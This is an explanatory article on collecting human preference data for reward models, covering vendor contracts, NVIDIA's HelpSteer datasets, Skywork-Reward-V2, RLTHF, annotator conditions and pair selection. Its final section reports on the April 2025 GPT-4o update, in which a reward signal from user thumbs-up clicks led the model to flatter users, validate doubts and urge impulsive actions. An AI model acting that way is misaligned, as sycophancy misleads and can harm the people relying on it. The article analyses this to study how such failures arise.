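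Before the first delivery, the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, including priorities and difficult cases. The buyer has to reserve annotators for mathematics or coding weeks ahead, because vendors allocate people to projects much as AI companies allocate computing time. A buyer who realises it would be better to wait for the next model often can't postpone the work.

The buyer uses the first weeks for calibration, narrowing its goals and improving the procedure, and expects to throw away a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

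This schedule leaves little time for training. If a buyer needs three weeks to load a batch, retrain the reward model, update the policy and evaluate it, the first results arrive with the fourth batch. By then, a fault in the instructions may have affected more than half of the contract. Lambert warns that a team doing this for the first time may see no gain, yet has to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it doesn't trust. Comparisons that don't fit the buyer's training pipeline often go stale. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model. Example answers for SFT are less urgent to buy because they don't depend on the current policy.

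According to Lambert, some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, and standard contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human preference datasets are from NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also trains language models.

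### Three annotators for every answer

For its first dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), NVIDIA used 200 annotators, and only one judged each answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that candidates took a training course and did preliminary assignments, and only those who passed could join. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept most of that screening but used about 1,000 annotators, all in the United States and supplied by Scale AI. At least three of them rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated the answer.

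NVIDIA measured agreement between annotators with weighted Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It counts a disagreement of four points 16 times as heavily as a disagreement of one. For helpfulness, κ was 0.465 at first. NVIDIA and Scale AI then clarified the guidelines on difficult cases, such as whether coherence depends on earlier turns. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and Scale AI removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with the others. NVIDIA also kept only the three judgements of each answer that were closest to each other. κ rose to 0.706, and then to 0.791 after NVIDIA dropped another 10% of the samples.

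NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of all annotations, which fits Lambert's warning about waste. If three annotations remained per answer, annotators had made about six for each answer published.

The final HelpSteer2 dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each. A Llama 3 reward model trained on it scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The same model trained on Anthropic's 2022 dataset, which has about 15 times as many comparisons, scored 73.9%. HelpSteer2's answers came from much stronger models than those in Anthropic's dataset, so the difference is not due to careful annotation alone.

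### What the agreement figures measure

The annotators had also compared the answers while rating them, and NVIDIA published these comparisons later. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) describes six options, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and a seventh for pairs in which neither answer was valid. The annotators had to justify each choice in writing.

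The guidelines ranked instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They also told annotators to choose "much better" if one answer was correct and the other wrong, and "slightly better" only if the answers did not differ in correctness or instruction-following. If everything else was equal, annotators were to prefer the shorter answer. Such definitions should reduce the kind of drift in ratings that OpenAI saw in 2019.

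NVIDIA combined the judgements on each pair into a single preference by averaging the three closest. It discarded pairs for which these three differed by more than two points. For example, if four annotators answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be discarded. This removed 10% of the pairs. NVIDIA also excluded another 22% from training because their average was zero, leaving 7,118 pairs.

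The raw preferences had a κ of 0.489. Removing outliers and disputed pairs raised it to 0.843, and then removing ties raised it to 0.878. No annotator changed a judgement, so the whole rise comes from selection. Even if three annotators chose among the six options at random, discarding every pair with a spread above two would leave 28% of the pairs, with a κ of about 0.8.

NVIDIA's annotators were clearly not guessing, since far fewer of their pairs failed the test. But a buyer who wants to know how well annotators understand the task should look at κ before filtering and the share of data the filter removes. Filtering may still produce better training data. The related *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) inspected early judgements and found that outliers tended to be mistaken. However, the rule would also exclude a lone annotator who had looked up a fact the others missed.

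### Ratings against preferences

Because the same annotators had rated and compared the same answers, Wang and colleagues could test whether reward models learn more from ratings or from preferences. One model learned to predict the helpfulness rating. Others used the Bradley–Terry loss, either in its usual form, with Llama 2's margin, or multiplied by the preference strength m, which runs from 1 to 3:

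loss = −m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

With this loss, a "much better" comparison counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. Once the chosen answer scores four points above the rejected one, this loss hardly pushes the scores further apart, while a loss with a margin of 3 still pushes about five times as hard.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
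| Preferences, direction only | 91.5% |
| Preferences, with a margin for strength | 91.5% |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7% |

The gap between ratings and weighted preferences is too small to be meaningful, because the standard error of a score near 93% on this test is at least half a point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. Preference strength helped when used as a weight but had no effect when used as a margin.

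Combining ratings with comparisons worked best, and extrapolating the model's weights then raised the score to 94.1%. Comparisons evidently add something to ratings, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. However, annotators always rated the answers before comparing them, so their choices may partly follow from their ratings.

The written justifications were less useful for training. A model trained to write a justification before naming the better answer scored 88.1%, while one trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0%.

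### Specialists and a second vendor

HelpSteer2 left out code and languages other than English because its annotators couldn't judge them. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA bought comparisons from separate pools of specialists. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency for other languages. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI managed the English-language work, and a vendor called Translated managed the rest.

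| Subset | Pairs | Weighted κ after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 |
| Other languages | 8,063 | 0.857 |
| **All** | **40,476** | **0.890** |

Three to five annotators judged each pair, again with a short justification, and NVIDIA filtered the results in the same way as before.

Scale AI's annotators mostly answered "better", while Translated's more often answered "slightly better", so many of Translated's pairs averaged out at zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the prompts in other languages were easier and the answers closer together. NVIDIA weights comparisons by preference strength, so if the first explanation is right, the way a vendor trains its annotators affects how much weight its data gets.

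In a related task from the same purchase, some annotators wrote feedback on an answer and others edited the answer based on that feedback. At first, many editors ignored the feedback and made whatever changes they thought were needed. They also tended to shorten answers, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. NVIDIA had part of the work redone and, as Wang and colleagues explain, used the bad edits as rejected examples.

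Reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference beat the best earlier models on two tests of telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On RM-Bench, where the right and wrong answers can differ by a single word, a model trained only on the non-English pairs scored 82.4%, compared with the previous best of 70.1%. On JudgeBench, a model trained on the combined English subsets scored 73.7%, compared with the previous best of 64.3%.

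These gains overstate the value of the new data. The same starting model scored 77.3% and 68.6% when trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, and 78.5% and 68.9% when trained on all of HelpSteer3-Preference. HelpSteer3-Preference has several times as many comparisons, but it added only about one point on the first test and almost nothing on the second. The headline results come from subsets that scored unusually well on these same tests.

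The English model was also strongly biased toward long answers. When both answers were concise, it chose the right one in 84.6% of cases, but only in 59.8% when the wrong answer was long. For the model trained on other languages, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. Yet when NVIDIA trained a policy against each reward model, the English one raised the score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0, while the other raised it to 69.8. Arena Hard's judge is also a language model and may share the bias toward long answers. Either way, a buyer can't assume that the reward model with the best test score will produce the best policy.

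### What a fixed dataset leaves out

In HelpSteer3-Preference, the two answers in each pair came from different models, drawn from 17 that were popular in August 2024. They did not include Llama 3.3, the model NVIDIA then trained. The reward model had learned to compare, for example, a Gemma answer with a Mistral answer, but during Llama 3.3's training it had to compare answers from a single model that was missing from its own training data. Lambert cites research in which on-policy data was particularly important compared with datasets that pool answers from popular models.

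NVIDIA's results are mixed on how much it hurts a policy to use preference data collected on other models' answers. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, the starting policy, Llama 3.1, scored 55.7 on Arena Hard. DPO on the fixed pairs lowered the score to about 53, though it brought small gains on two other tests. PPO, which trains on the policy's own new answers, reached 58.6. REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt, reached 85.0. A reward model trained on other models' answers can evidently guide one large update. The gap between PPO and REINFORCE also shows that the choice of algorithm can matter more than whether the policy trains on new answers.

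The experiments didn't include a second round of annotation. If annotators had compared the improved policy's answers, NVIDIA could have checked whether the reward model still scored them accurately. But any developer can reuse a fixed dataset, while comparisons of one company's policy become less useful to that company within a few rounds and may never have suited anyone else's model.

### Calibration in the Polish PLLuM project

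*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki et al., 2025) describes a government-funded project in which six Polish institutions developed a family of language models. The project separated calibration from production. About 40% of the annotators were the project's own staff, and the rest came from KODA.AI, a vendor that won a competitive tender.

External candidates rated model answers on a five-point scale, corrected errors and wrote better answers where the model's were inadequate. The project received 70 applications and chose people who knew the subject, matched the experts' ratings and justified their own clearly. Meta's tests for Llama 2 had covered much the same skills.

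Each annotator then worked through 100 samples that experts had already labelled and received an individual report. The group discussed errors and difficult cases. Only those who agreed with the experts often enough could move on to real data. Senior reviewers later spot-checked every batch for odd patterns, such as too many ties, unexplained extreme ratings or signs of fatigue. Only specially trained staff at one of the institutes saw prompts on controversial or harmful subjects.

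This procedure should waste less data than Lambert's calibration weeks, because annotators make their first mistakes on samples not meant for training. However, it requires experts to label those samples in advance, and it prepares annotators only for the kinds of answers the samples contain. A developer whose policy changes every few weeks would have to keep replacing the labeled samples.

Annotation began in September 2024, and by 22 October the fourth version of the dataset had 57,374 pairs. Most came from rankings of four answers. If no answer was good enough, the annotator wrote a fifth, which ranked first and raised the maximum number of pairs per ranking from six to ten.

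### Pay, short notice and chatbots

Advertised pay for specialists can be high. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys $400 an hour. An advertised hourly rate is a poor guide to annual income because the hours aren't guaranteed.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya who lost her marketing work to AI and applied to Mercor. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. An AI system interviewed her, and she had to install monitoring software. Her first job was to write prompts, ideal answers and criteria for judging them, for a client whose name she never learned. Mercor paused the project two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Her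 next offer, to rate chatbot conversations, came on a Sunday evening. The introductory meeting was 45 minutes after she signed.

One person's experience can't show what is typical, but *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes similar complaints from American data workers, including unpaid training, waiting for work, time pressure and unclear standards of evaluation. Such conditions make it harder to calibrate annotators. If a buyer spends two weeks teaching annotators the task and they leave, that work is lost, and annotators who aren't paid for training have little reason to study long guidelines.

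Vendors describe their treatment of annotators more favourably. Scale AI promises "fair and competitive pay" that depends on skill, project and local living costs, along with round-the-clock support and an anonymous hotline. NVIDIA's papers have repeated this statement almost unchanged since *HelpSteer*. Translated says that active annotators earn at least the local minimum wage and can appeal against bad reviews. Neither statement gives a rate of pay.

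Some annotators use a chatbot to do their work. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that contractors lost their places on ChatGPT-related projects for this reason, and that the rules banned ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times, 2026) adds that the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for AI use. These are second-hand reports of several dismissals, so they don't show how common the practice is.

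If annotators use a chatbot to choose between responses, the reward model may learn the chatbot's preferences while the developer believes it is learning people's. Some developers use models as judges deliberately, but they know which judgements came from a model. Checks on agreement can make this worse. If three annotators consult the same chatbot, they will agree closely, and a filter that removes outliers will discard the work of the annotator who judged honestly.

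NVIDIA banned the use of language models for this work, and both its vendors took measures to prevent it. HelpSteer2-Preference also provides some indirect evidence that people made most of the choices. Its annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a much weaker effect of position than the 25% to 75% that Wang and colleagues cite for GPT-4 and Claude as judges. However, newer chatbots may be less sensitive to the order of the answers.

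### What developers disclose about annotators

NVIDIA is unusually open about how it collects preference data. Chalkidis graded how well the published documents of six model families answered ten questions, from 0 for no information to 4 for complete information. Only GPT, Claude and Llama ever had detailed documents, and these date from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's documents from GPT-4 to GPT-5 added nothing about hiring or training annotators. Google said only that it had collected pairs of preferences from human raters for its open Gemma models, and Alibaba didn't explain how it chose annotators for its Qwen models.

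Chalkidis suggests several reasons besides commercial secrecy for developers' silence about annotators. Developers now write mostly about reasoning and other new abilities, they may have changed little in how they collect preferences, and models produce more of the training data. He also objects that this silence hides the labour the models depend on. It also prevents readers from telling whether a new model's preference data came from 40 screened people, thousands of freelancers or another model.

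Anthropic's newer documents describe its use of vendors only briefly. In the one for Claude 3, Anthropic says that outside platforms are "responsible for engaging and managing data workers", whose tasks include selecting preferred outputs. The later system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists similar tasks. Developers that use vendors can still publish the details, as NVIDIA did with its annotators' locations, admission requirements and agreement with one another. But NVIDIA collected its data for release, and Chalkidis notes that nobody outside the large developers knows how closely such public datasets resemble their private ones.

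## Skywork-Reward-V2 and the division of labelling between people and models, 2025

For its later datasets, NVIDIA paid at least three people to judge every pair of answers. The Chinese company Skywork AI had fewer than 20 annotators check a small share of its data, then used their judgements to guide language models that labelled the rest. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how the company cut 40 million public comparisons down to a training set of 26 million. Skywork repeated the procedure eight times, retraining only the reward model each time. It had no policy to update, and the answers came from whatever models the public datasets had used.

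### From 80,000 comparisons to 26 million

Skywork took its comparisons from more than 40 sources on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Language models had written the prompt, the answers or both in over 99% of the comparisons. Pooling such data does little by itself, since a reward model trained on all the popular public datasets averaged 68.9% on seven benchmarks, slightly less than the 69.4% from the best single dataset.

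Suppose someone asks when a medieval bridge was finished, and the two answers give different dates. Skywork's procedure would handle this comparison as follows:

1. Language models attach five attributes: the type of task, whether the choice is objective, how controversial it is, what the user would want from an answer, and a guideline for judging this particular pair. Here the guideline might be to check the date before considering style.
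2. An annotator verifies the choice. Annotators have to use a search engine for facts and a language model to run code. They may consult chatbots on anything else, but must make the final judgement themselves.
3. The researchers train a reward model on comparisons labelled by language models, then test it on the human-verified ones. Say it gives the correct date only a 30% chance of being preferred.
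4. Because the reward model got this comparison wrong, the system fetches the eight most similar ones from the pool, perhaps other questions about old buildings. If the reward model had given the right answer a probability p above 50%, the system would have fetched 8(1 − p) comparisons, rounded up. That makes four at 60% and one at 95%.
5. Several language models label the new comparisons. Their prompts include up to eight similar human-verified examples, which may now include the bridge. Each model answers several times, and the system combines the answers within each model and then across models.

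The next iteration starts with a reward model trained on the larger set. At this stage the human labels serve mainly to test the reward model and to show the language models how to judge.

After eight iterations, Liu and colleagues processed the remaining comparisons without people. They trained a second reward model on only the human-verified comparisons. They kept a public comparison if its label matched the output of this model and that of either the best earlier reward model or the language models.

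| Stage | Comparisons | Who labelled or checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 80,000 | Annotators and language models |
| Eight iterations | Just under 1 million | Annotators and language models |
| Automatic stage | About 39 million | Reward models and language models |
| Final training set | 26 million | |

The paper reports fewer than 500,000 human-verified comparisons. The number is probably nearer 100,000, because the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months. That would be roughly 0.4% of the final training set. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 each, these labels would have cost between $8,000 and $82,000, excluding the language models and the unpaid work of the authors who joined in. Even the higher price is far below what Lambert's estimates imply for Llama 2.

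### How much the human labels added

Skywork's main reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. Most of the benchmarks have labels made at least partly by machine, so the most direct test of human preference is a set of votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. On those votes, the new model's accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 64.2% for the earlier model. Reinforcement learning with the new model also produced better policies. A Llama model averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks after SFT, 34.4 after reinforcement learning with the better of two older Skywork reward models, and 40.9 with the new one.

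To see what people contributed, Liu and colleagues repeated the eight iterations without human labels. The table gives average benchmark scores from an early version of the dataset.

| Iteration | Uncurated data | Filtered by models alone | Filtered with human guidance | With human guidance, plus reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
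| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The last column shows results after adding back the comparisons that the filter had discarded, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. By the eighth iteration, this raised the score by four points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it, presumably because the models alone were worse at identifying wrong labels. The same method raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's score from 85.8% to 88.6%.

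In the first iteration, "human guidance" included a lot of help from machines. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. This could be chance, because the sets of comparisons used in the test differed by up to 0.6 points to begin with. With the attributes written by language models, the gain was 1.1 points, and with search engines and chatbots as well it was 3.2. Filtering the data with language models but no human examples improved the reward model by 0.1 points. People and models together clearly did better than either alone, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the 3.2 points came from the annotators' own judgement and how much from better tools.

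The result may also depend on the language models available at the time. Liu and colleagues combined all the language models they had used into one judge, which averaged 86.0% on the benchmarks, about the same as the main reward model. The combined judge was better at recognising correct answers but worse on most of the other tests. Later models may need less human guidance, at least on questions with a right answer.

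### Preferences that drop out

If an annotator couldn't decide which answer was better, Skywork discarded the comparison. Some of these were little loss, because the user had asked something vague and both answers asked for clarification in slightly different words. But annotators also started with comparisons that the language models had marked as objective and uncontroversial, and judged each one by the guideline written for it instead of by their own taste.

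These choices affect whose preferences the reward model learns. Suppose some people want a blunt answer to a question about a failing relationship and others want a gentle one. An annotator who sees the merits of both would discard the comparison. If the guideline calls for empathy, the annotator picks the gentle answer regardless of their own preference. The automatic stage then removes or reverses comparisons that conflict with what the reward model learned from such labels, so it can treat a minority's preference as an error.

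Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not fully capture minority preferences. They avoided conflicting preferences partly because, in early trials, reward models trained on them tended to pick up irrelevant patterns such as text formatting. Llama 3's filter had also removed comparisons where the two answers were close, but only after annotators had said which answer they preferred and by how much.

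### Sending people only the doubtful labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, limited human work further. In their method, developed mainly at Microsoft, a language model labels the whole dataset and people check only the labels most likely to be wrong.

A reward model trained on machine labels can help find mistakes in them. If most of the labels are right, the model learns the pattern they share, and a wrong label stands out because the model gives the answer labelled as rejected a higher score. Xu and colleagues sort all the comparisons by the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. They trust labels with a large positive gap and automatically reverse those with a strongly negative one. People then check comparisons, starting with those just above the cutoff for reversal. Xu and colleagues set the cutoffs at bends in the curve of sorted gaps.

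The next reward model trains on the trusted machine labels and the human labels. Xu and colleagues repeat each human label four times so that the far more numerous machine labels don't outweigh it. They also exclude a band of doubtful machine labels, and narrow that band as the data gets cleaner. To save effort, they do all this on a random quarter of the dataset, then use the final reward model to relabel the full dataset. Each iteration requires people to label 1% of the full dataset.

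The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the first labeller.

| | Anthropic's conversations | OpenAI's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons with human labels | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy, GPT-4o labels only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy, with targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate of DPO policy, GPT-4o labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
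| Win rate, as many human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, human labels throughout | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates are against the SFT model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. In a separate test on Anthropic's data, with a weaker first labeller, five iterations without people raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%. Accuracy reached at most 76.0% when human labels were added but neither repeated nor combined with leaving out doubtful machine labels. The full method reached 87.7%.

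However, the "human" labels in this study came from existing datasets. Xu and colleagues had first trained a reward model on all of them and reversed those that didn't match its predictions, which changed 25% of Anthropic's labels and 20% of OpenAI's. The researchers say this corrected annotators' mistakes, and policies trained on the changed labels did have higher win rates. But it also replaced people's real, inconsistent choices with ones that a reward model can predict. That probably explains accuracies near 90% on Anthropic's data, where Anthropic's own reward model had reached 67 to 74%. The method nominally needs only 6% of the human effort, but producing the corrected labels took all of it. The saving would likely be smaller with ordinary annotators, who make mistakes most often on the doubtful pairs.

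### Which pairs are worth judging

Xu and colleagues chose among pairs that already had a machine label. In a round of RLHF, the developer has to choose before the pairs are labelled. If the policy generates eight answers to a prompt, there are 28 possible pairs, and paying annotators to judge them all would be wasteful.

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studied which answer pairs to label in repeated rounds of DPO. A DPO policy contains an implicit reward, so it can predict which of two answers an annotator would prefer, and by what margin. The study compared labelling the pairs with the smallest predicted margins, labelling those with the largest, and choosing pairs at random. The smallest margins gave the best policies and the largest gave the worst. Over three rounds, policies trained on small-margin pairs kept improving, while those trained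 on random pairs improved at first and then declined. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins after 15,000 small-margin pairs made the policy significantly worse.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the studies in which DPO learned best from pairs with a large gap in quality, because those studies measured the gap with a separate scoring model, whereas Yang and colleagues used the policy's own prediction. A pair with a small predicted margin can still have a clear winner, and then the label gives the policy new information. But a small predicted margin can also mean that the two answers are nearly identical. In Yang and colleagues' experiments a reward model supplied the labels, so they weren't affected by human fatigue or doubt, and every label cost the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators find some pairs harder than others.

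They also tested how to divide a fixed budget over three rounds. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate against GPT-4's answers was 12.1% when the rounds grew, 13.1% when they were equal, and 13.5% when they shrank. With the reward model as the judge, equal rounds did slightly better than shrinking ones, so the evidence is mainly against growing rounds. Llama 2's weekly batches grew about 45-fold, but Meta had practical reasons for that, and a difference of about one point is weak evidence against it.

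Later work has made the benefit of careful selection less certain. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random choice with an active selection method on the same labelling budget and found that random choice was hard to beat. However, the method it tested ends by picking the pairs with the *largest* implicit margins, which Yang and colleagues had also found to do worse than random choice. Picking the smallest margins may therefore still be useful. Researchers are still proposing new selection methods, such as *CoAct* (2026), which combines human and AI labelling and uses random choice as one of its baselines. In *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) took the simpler approach of filtering the answers before people labelled them.

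### Judging before seeing the machine's opinion

All these methods rely on people to correct the models, which works only if people judge independently. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 annotators on subjective labelling tasks. Suggestions from a language model made them more confident but no faster, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. Grading the model against these labels then raised its score on some categories by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

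In Skywork-Reward-V2's procedure, language models marked answers to objective questions as correct or incorrect before the annotator read them, to save time. This is probably worthwhile for a date or a piece of code, which the annotator can check. Where checking is harder, the annotator may accept the model's label, and the human-verified set meant to test the models will then contain the models' own labels.

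As a safeguard, *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) showed annotators an AI-written analysis only after they had submitted their own judgement, which they could then revise. They were judging AI agents that send messages for a user and may reveal too much. In one example, an aid worker asks an agent to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra rations. One version of the email gives names, family sizes and registration numbers, as requested. The other adds medical notes about malnourished children. The annotator marks whether each version leaks sensitive information or omits something useful, chooses the better one and explains why in at least 12 words.

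The analysis lists what each message contains and where the two differ, but doesn't label anything as private or relevant. It can therefore point an annotator to an overlooked detail without recommending a choice. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers from text, also hid the model's output until annotators had made a first judgement, and found that the model detected some things they had missed.

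Tamber and colleagues published 3,516 annotations by 599 people, who agreed on the preferred message 78% of the time. They don't report how often people changed their minds after seeing the analysis, and they had no control group that saw it first. The safeguard is sensible and takes little effort, but nobody has yet measured how well it works. A developer could do so by storing both the first and the revised judgement.

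The annotations then guided a language model, much as Skywork's verified examples did. During reinforcement learning, a judge model compared the agent's new messages using people's written comments on two earlier messages for the same task. This raised the share of a small agent's messages that neither leaked nor omitted anything from 19.1% to 32.6%. With a reward model trained on the annotators' choices and leak labels, but not their explanations, the share reached 26.1%.

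### Biases that reach the next round

Hiding the analysis from annotators can't prevent bias in which pairs they are shown. For PrivacyAlign, three language models first screened the pairs, and annotators saw a pair only if all three models agreed that at least one message leaked. Annotators would therefore seldom have seen the kinds of leak that the models routinely miss.

Targeted checking can miss biases in a similar way. Suppose the language model that labels the data rates long answers higher than people do. A reward model trained on its labels will learn the same preference and confidently predict those labels, so RLTHF would count them as trusted and people would rarely see them. If a developer used the method in every round, the policy would write longer answers, and the same language model would keep rating them highly. Voting across several models, as Skywork does, removes only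 the biases that the models don't share. Liu and colleagues noticed strong biases in different models' labels.

The obvious remedy is to have people judge a random sample of the labels that the models are sure about. Xu and colleagues do this once, at the start, with less than 0.1% of the data, which is enough to show whether the models grossly misunderstand the task but unlikely to show whether they mildly prefer longer responses. Liu and colleagues ran a more informative check after their automatic stage, in which people agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept and 92% of those it had reversed, compared with 71% and 60% when two older reward models did the filtering. The human-verified comparisons therefore brought the automatic labels much closer to human judgment, assuming that the people doing the checking hadn't consulted a chatbot first.

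## ChatGPT's user feedback and the withdrawn update of April 2025

Developers can also learn preferences from the people who use their models. ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, which gives OpenAI many free judgements of answers to real requests. In April 2025 the company added a reward signal based on these clicks when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. This sycophancy was so severe that OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

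OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is short and came out on 29 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and describes the training and the decision to launch.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

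The flattery was sometimes comic, as when a user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and the model replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees). OpenAI also reported more worrying effects, saying that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions at a time when many people had started asking it for deeply personal advice.

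### How the clicks entered the reward

OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one update. The April 2025 update combined changes to memory, the use of feedback and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

During reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a weighted combination of several reward signals, which measure such things as whether each answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI didn't publish the weights or explain how it turned clicks into a reward. Presumably it trained a reward model to predict the clicks.

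An invented example shows how an extra signal can change the outcome. Suppose the main reward signal scores a frank answer about the cereal cafe one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and reinforcement learning amplifies that small lead. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a reference model that produced both answers equally often, the best policy would give the flattering answer about seven times as often as the frank one.

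### The decision to launch

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions and tested the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. They released the one known internally as HH. The table combines their account with OpenAI's.

| Check | Result | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including on behaviour | Any test that tracked sycophancy |
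| Safety evaluations | HH was among the best candidates | Most harms that don't involve a malicious user |
| Expert testers, who talk to the model before launch | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off | A measurement to set against the other results |
| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily | Whether the answers they liked were sycophantic |

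The expert testers gave the only warning. OpenAI wrote that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had seemed off to the team, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI's account and the employees' may be compatible if the discussion never became a formal finding, but it is unclear how much the people who approved the launch had heard.

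OpenAI considered holding the update back based only on the testers' feedback, but launched it because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. Meta had a similar problem when it scored new versions of Llama 2 with reward models much like those used to train them. Asking people would normally expose overoptimisation, but the people in OpenAI's test liked the new version, and OpenAI mistakenly took this as proof that its answers were good.

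### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI established that the update included the new reward signal, that the model became noticeably more sycophantic and that no launch check tracked sycophancy. It was less certain of the cause, and its "early assessment" was that each of the changes "may have played a part". It believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

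Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, writing that OpenAI's teams found the cause to be too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. That is plausible, but neither of OpenAI's posts reports training the same update without the thumbs signal, which would settle the question.

OpenAI restored the version from late March to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding, and described it as more balanced. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included that one, had been too sycophantic. The signal added in April therefore can't explain all the flattery. Older uses of the same data may have contributed, since OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a regular part of how it teaches its models.

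### Why a click is not a comparison

A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down has usually seen only one answer, so they can't tell whether a better one was possible. The click also reflects the topic and the user's mood. When someone compares two answers to the same prompt, anything that affects both equally cancels out.

Users also choose when to react, whereas annotators have to judge every pair they are given. Suppose 1,000 people get a frank answer about their business plan and 1,000 get a flattering one. The frank answer earns 20 thumbs up and 20 down, and the flattering one earns 50 up and 5 down. Among those who clicked, 50% approved of the frank answer and 91% approved of the flattering one, but about 95% of all the users expressed no opinion.

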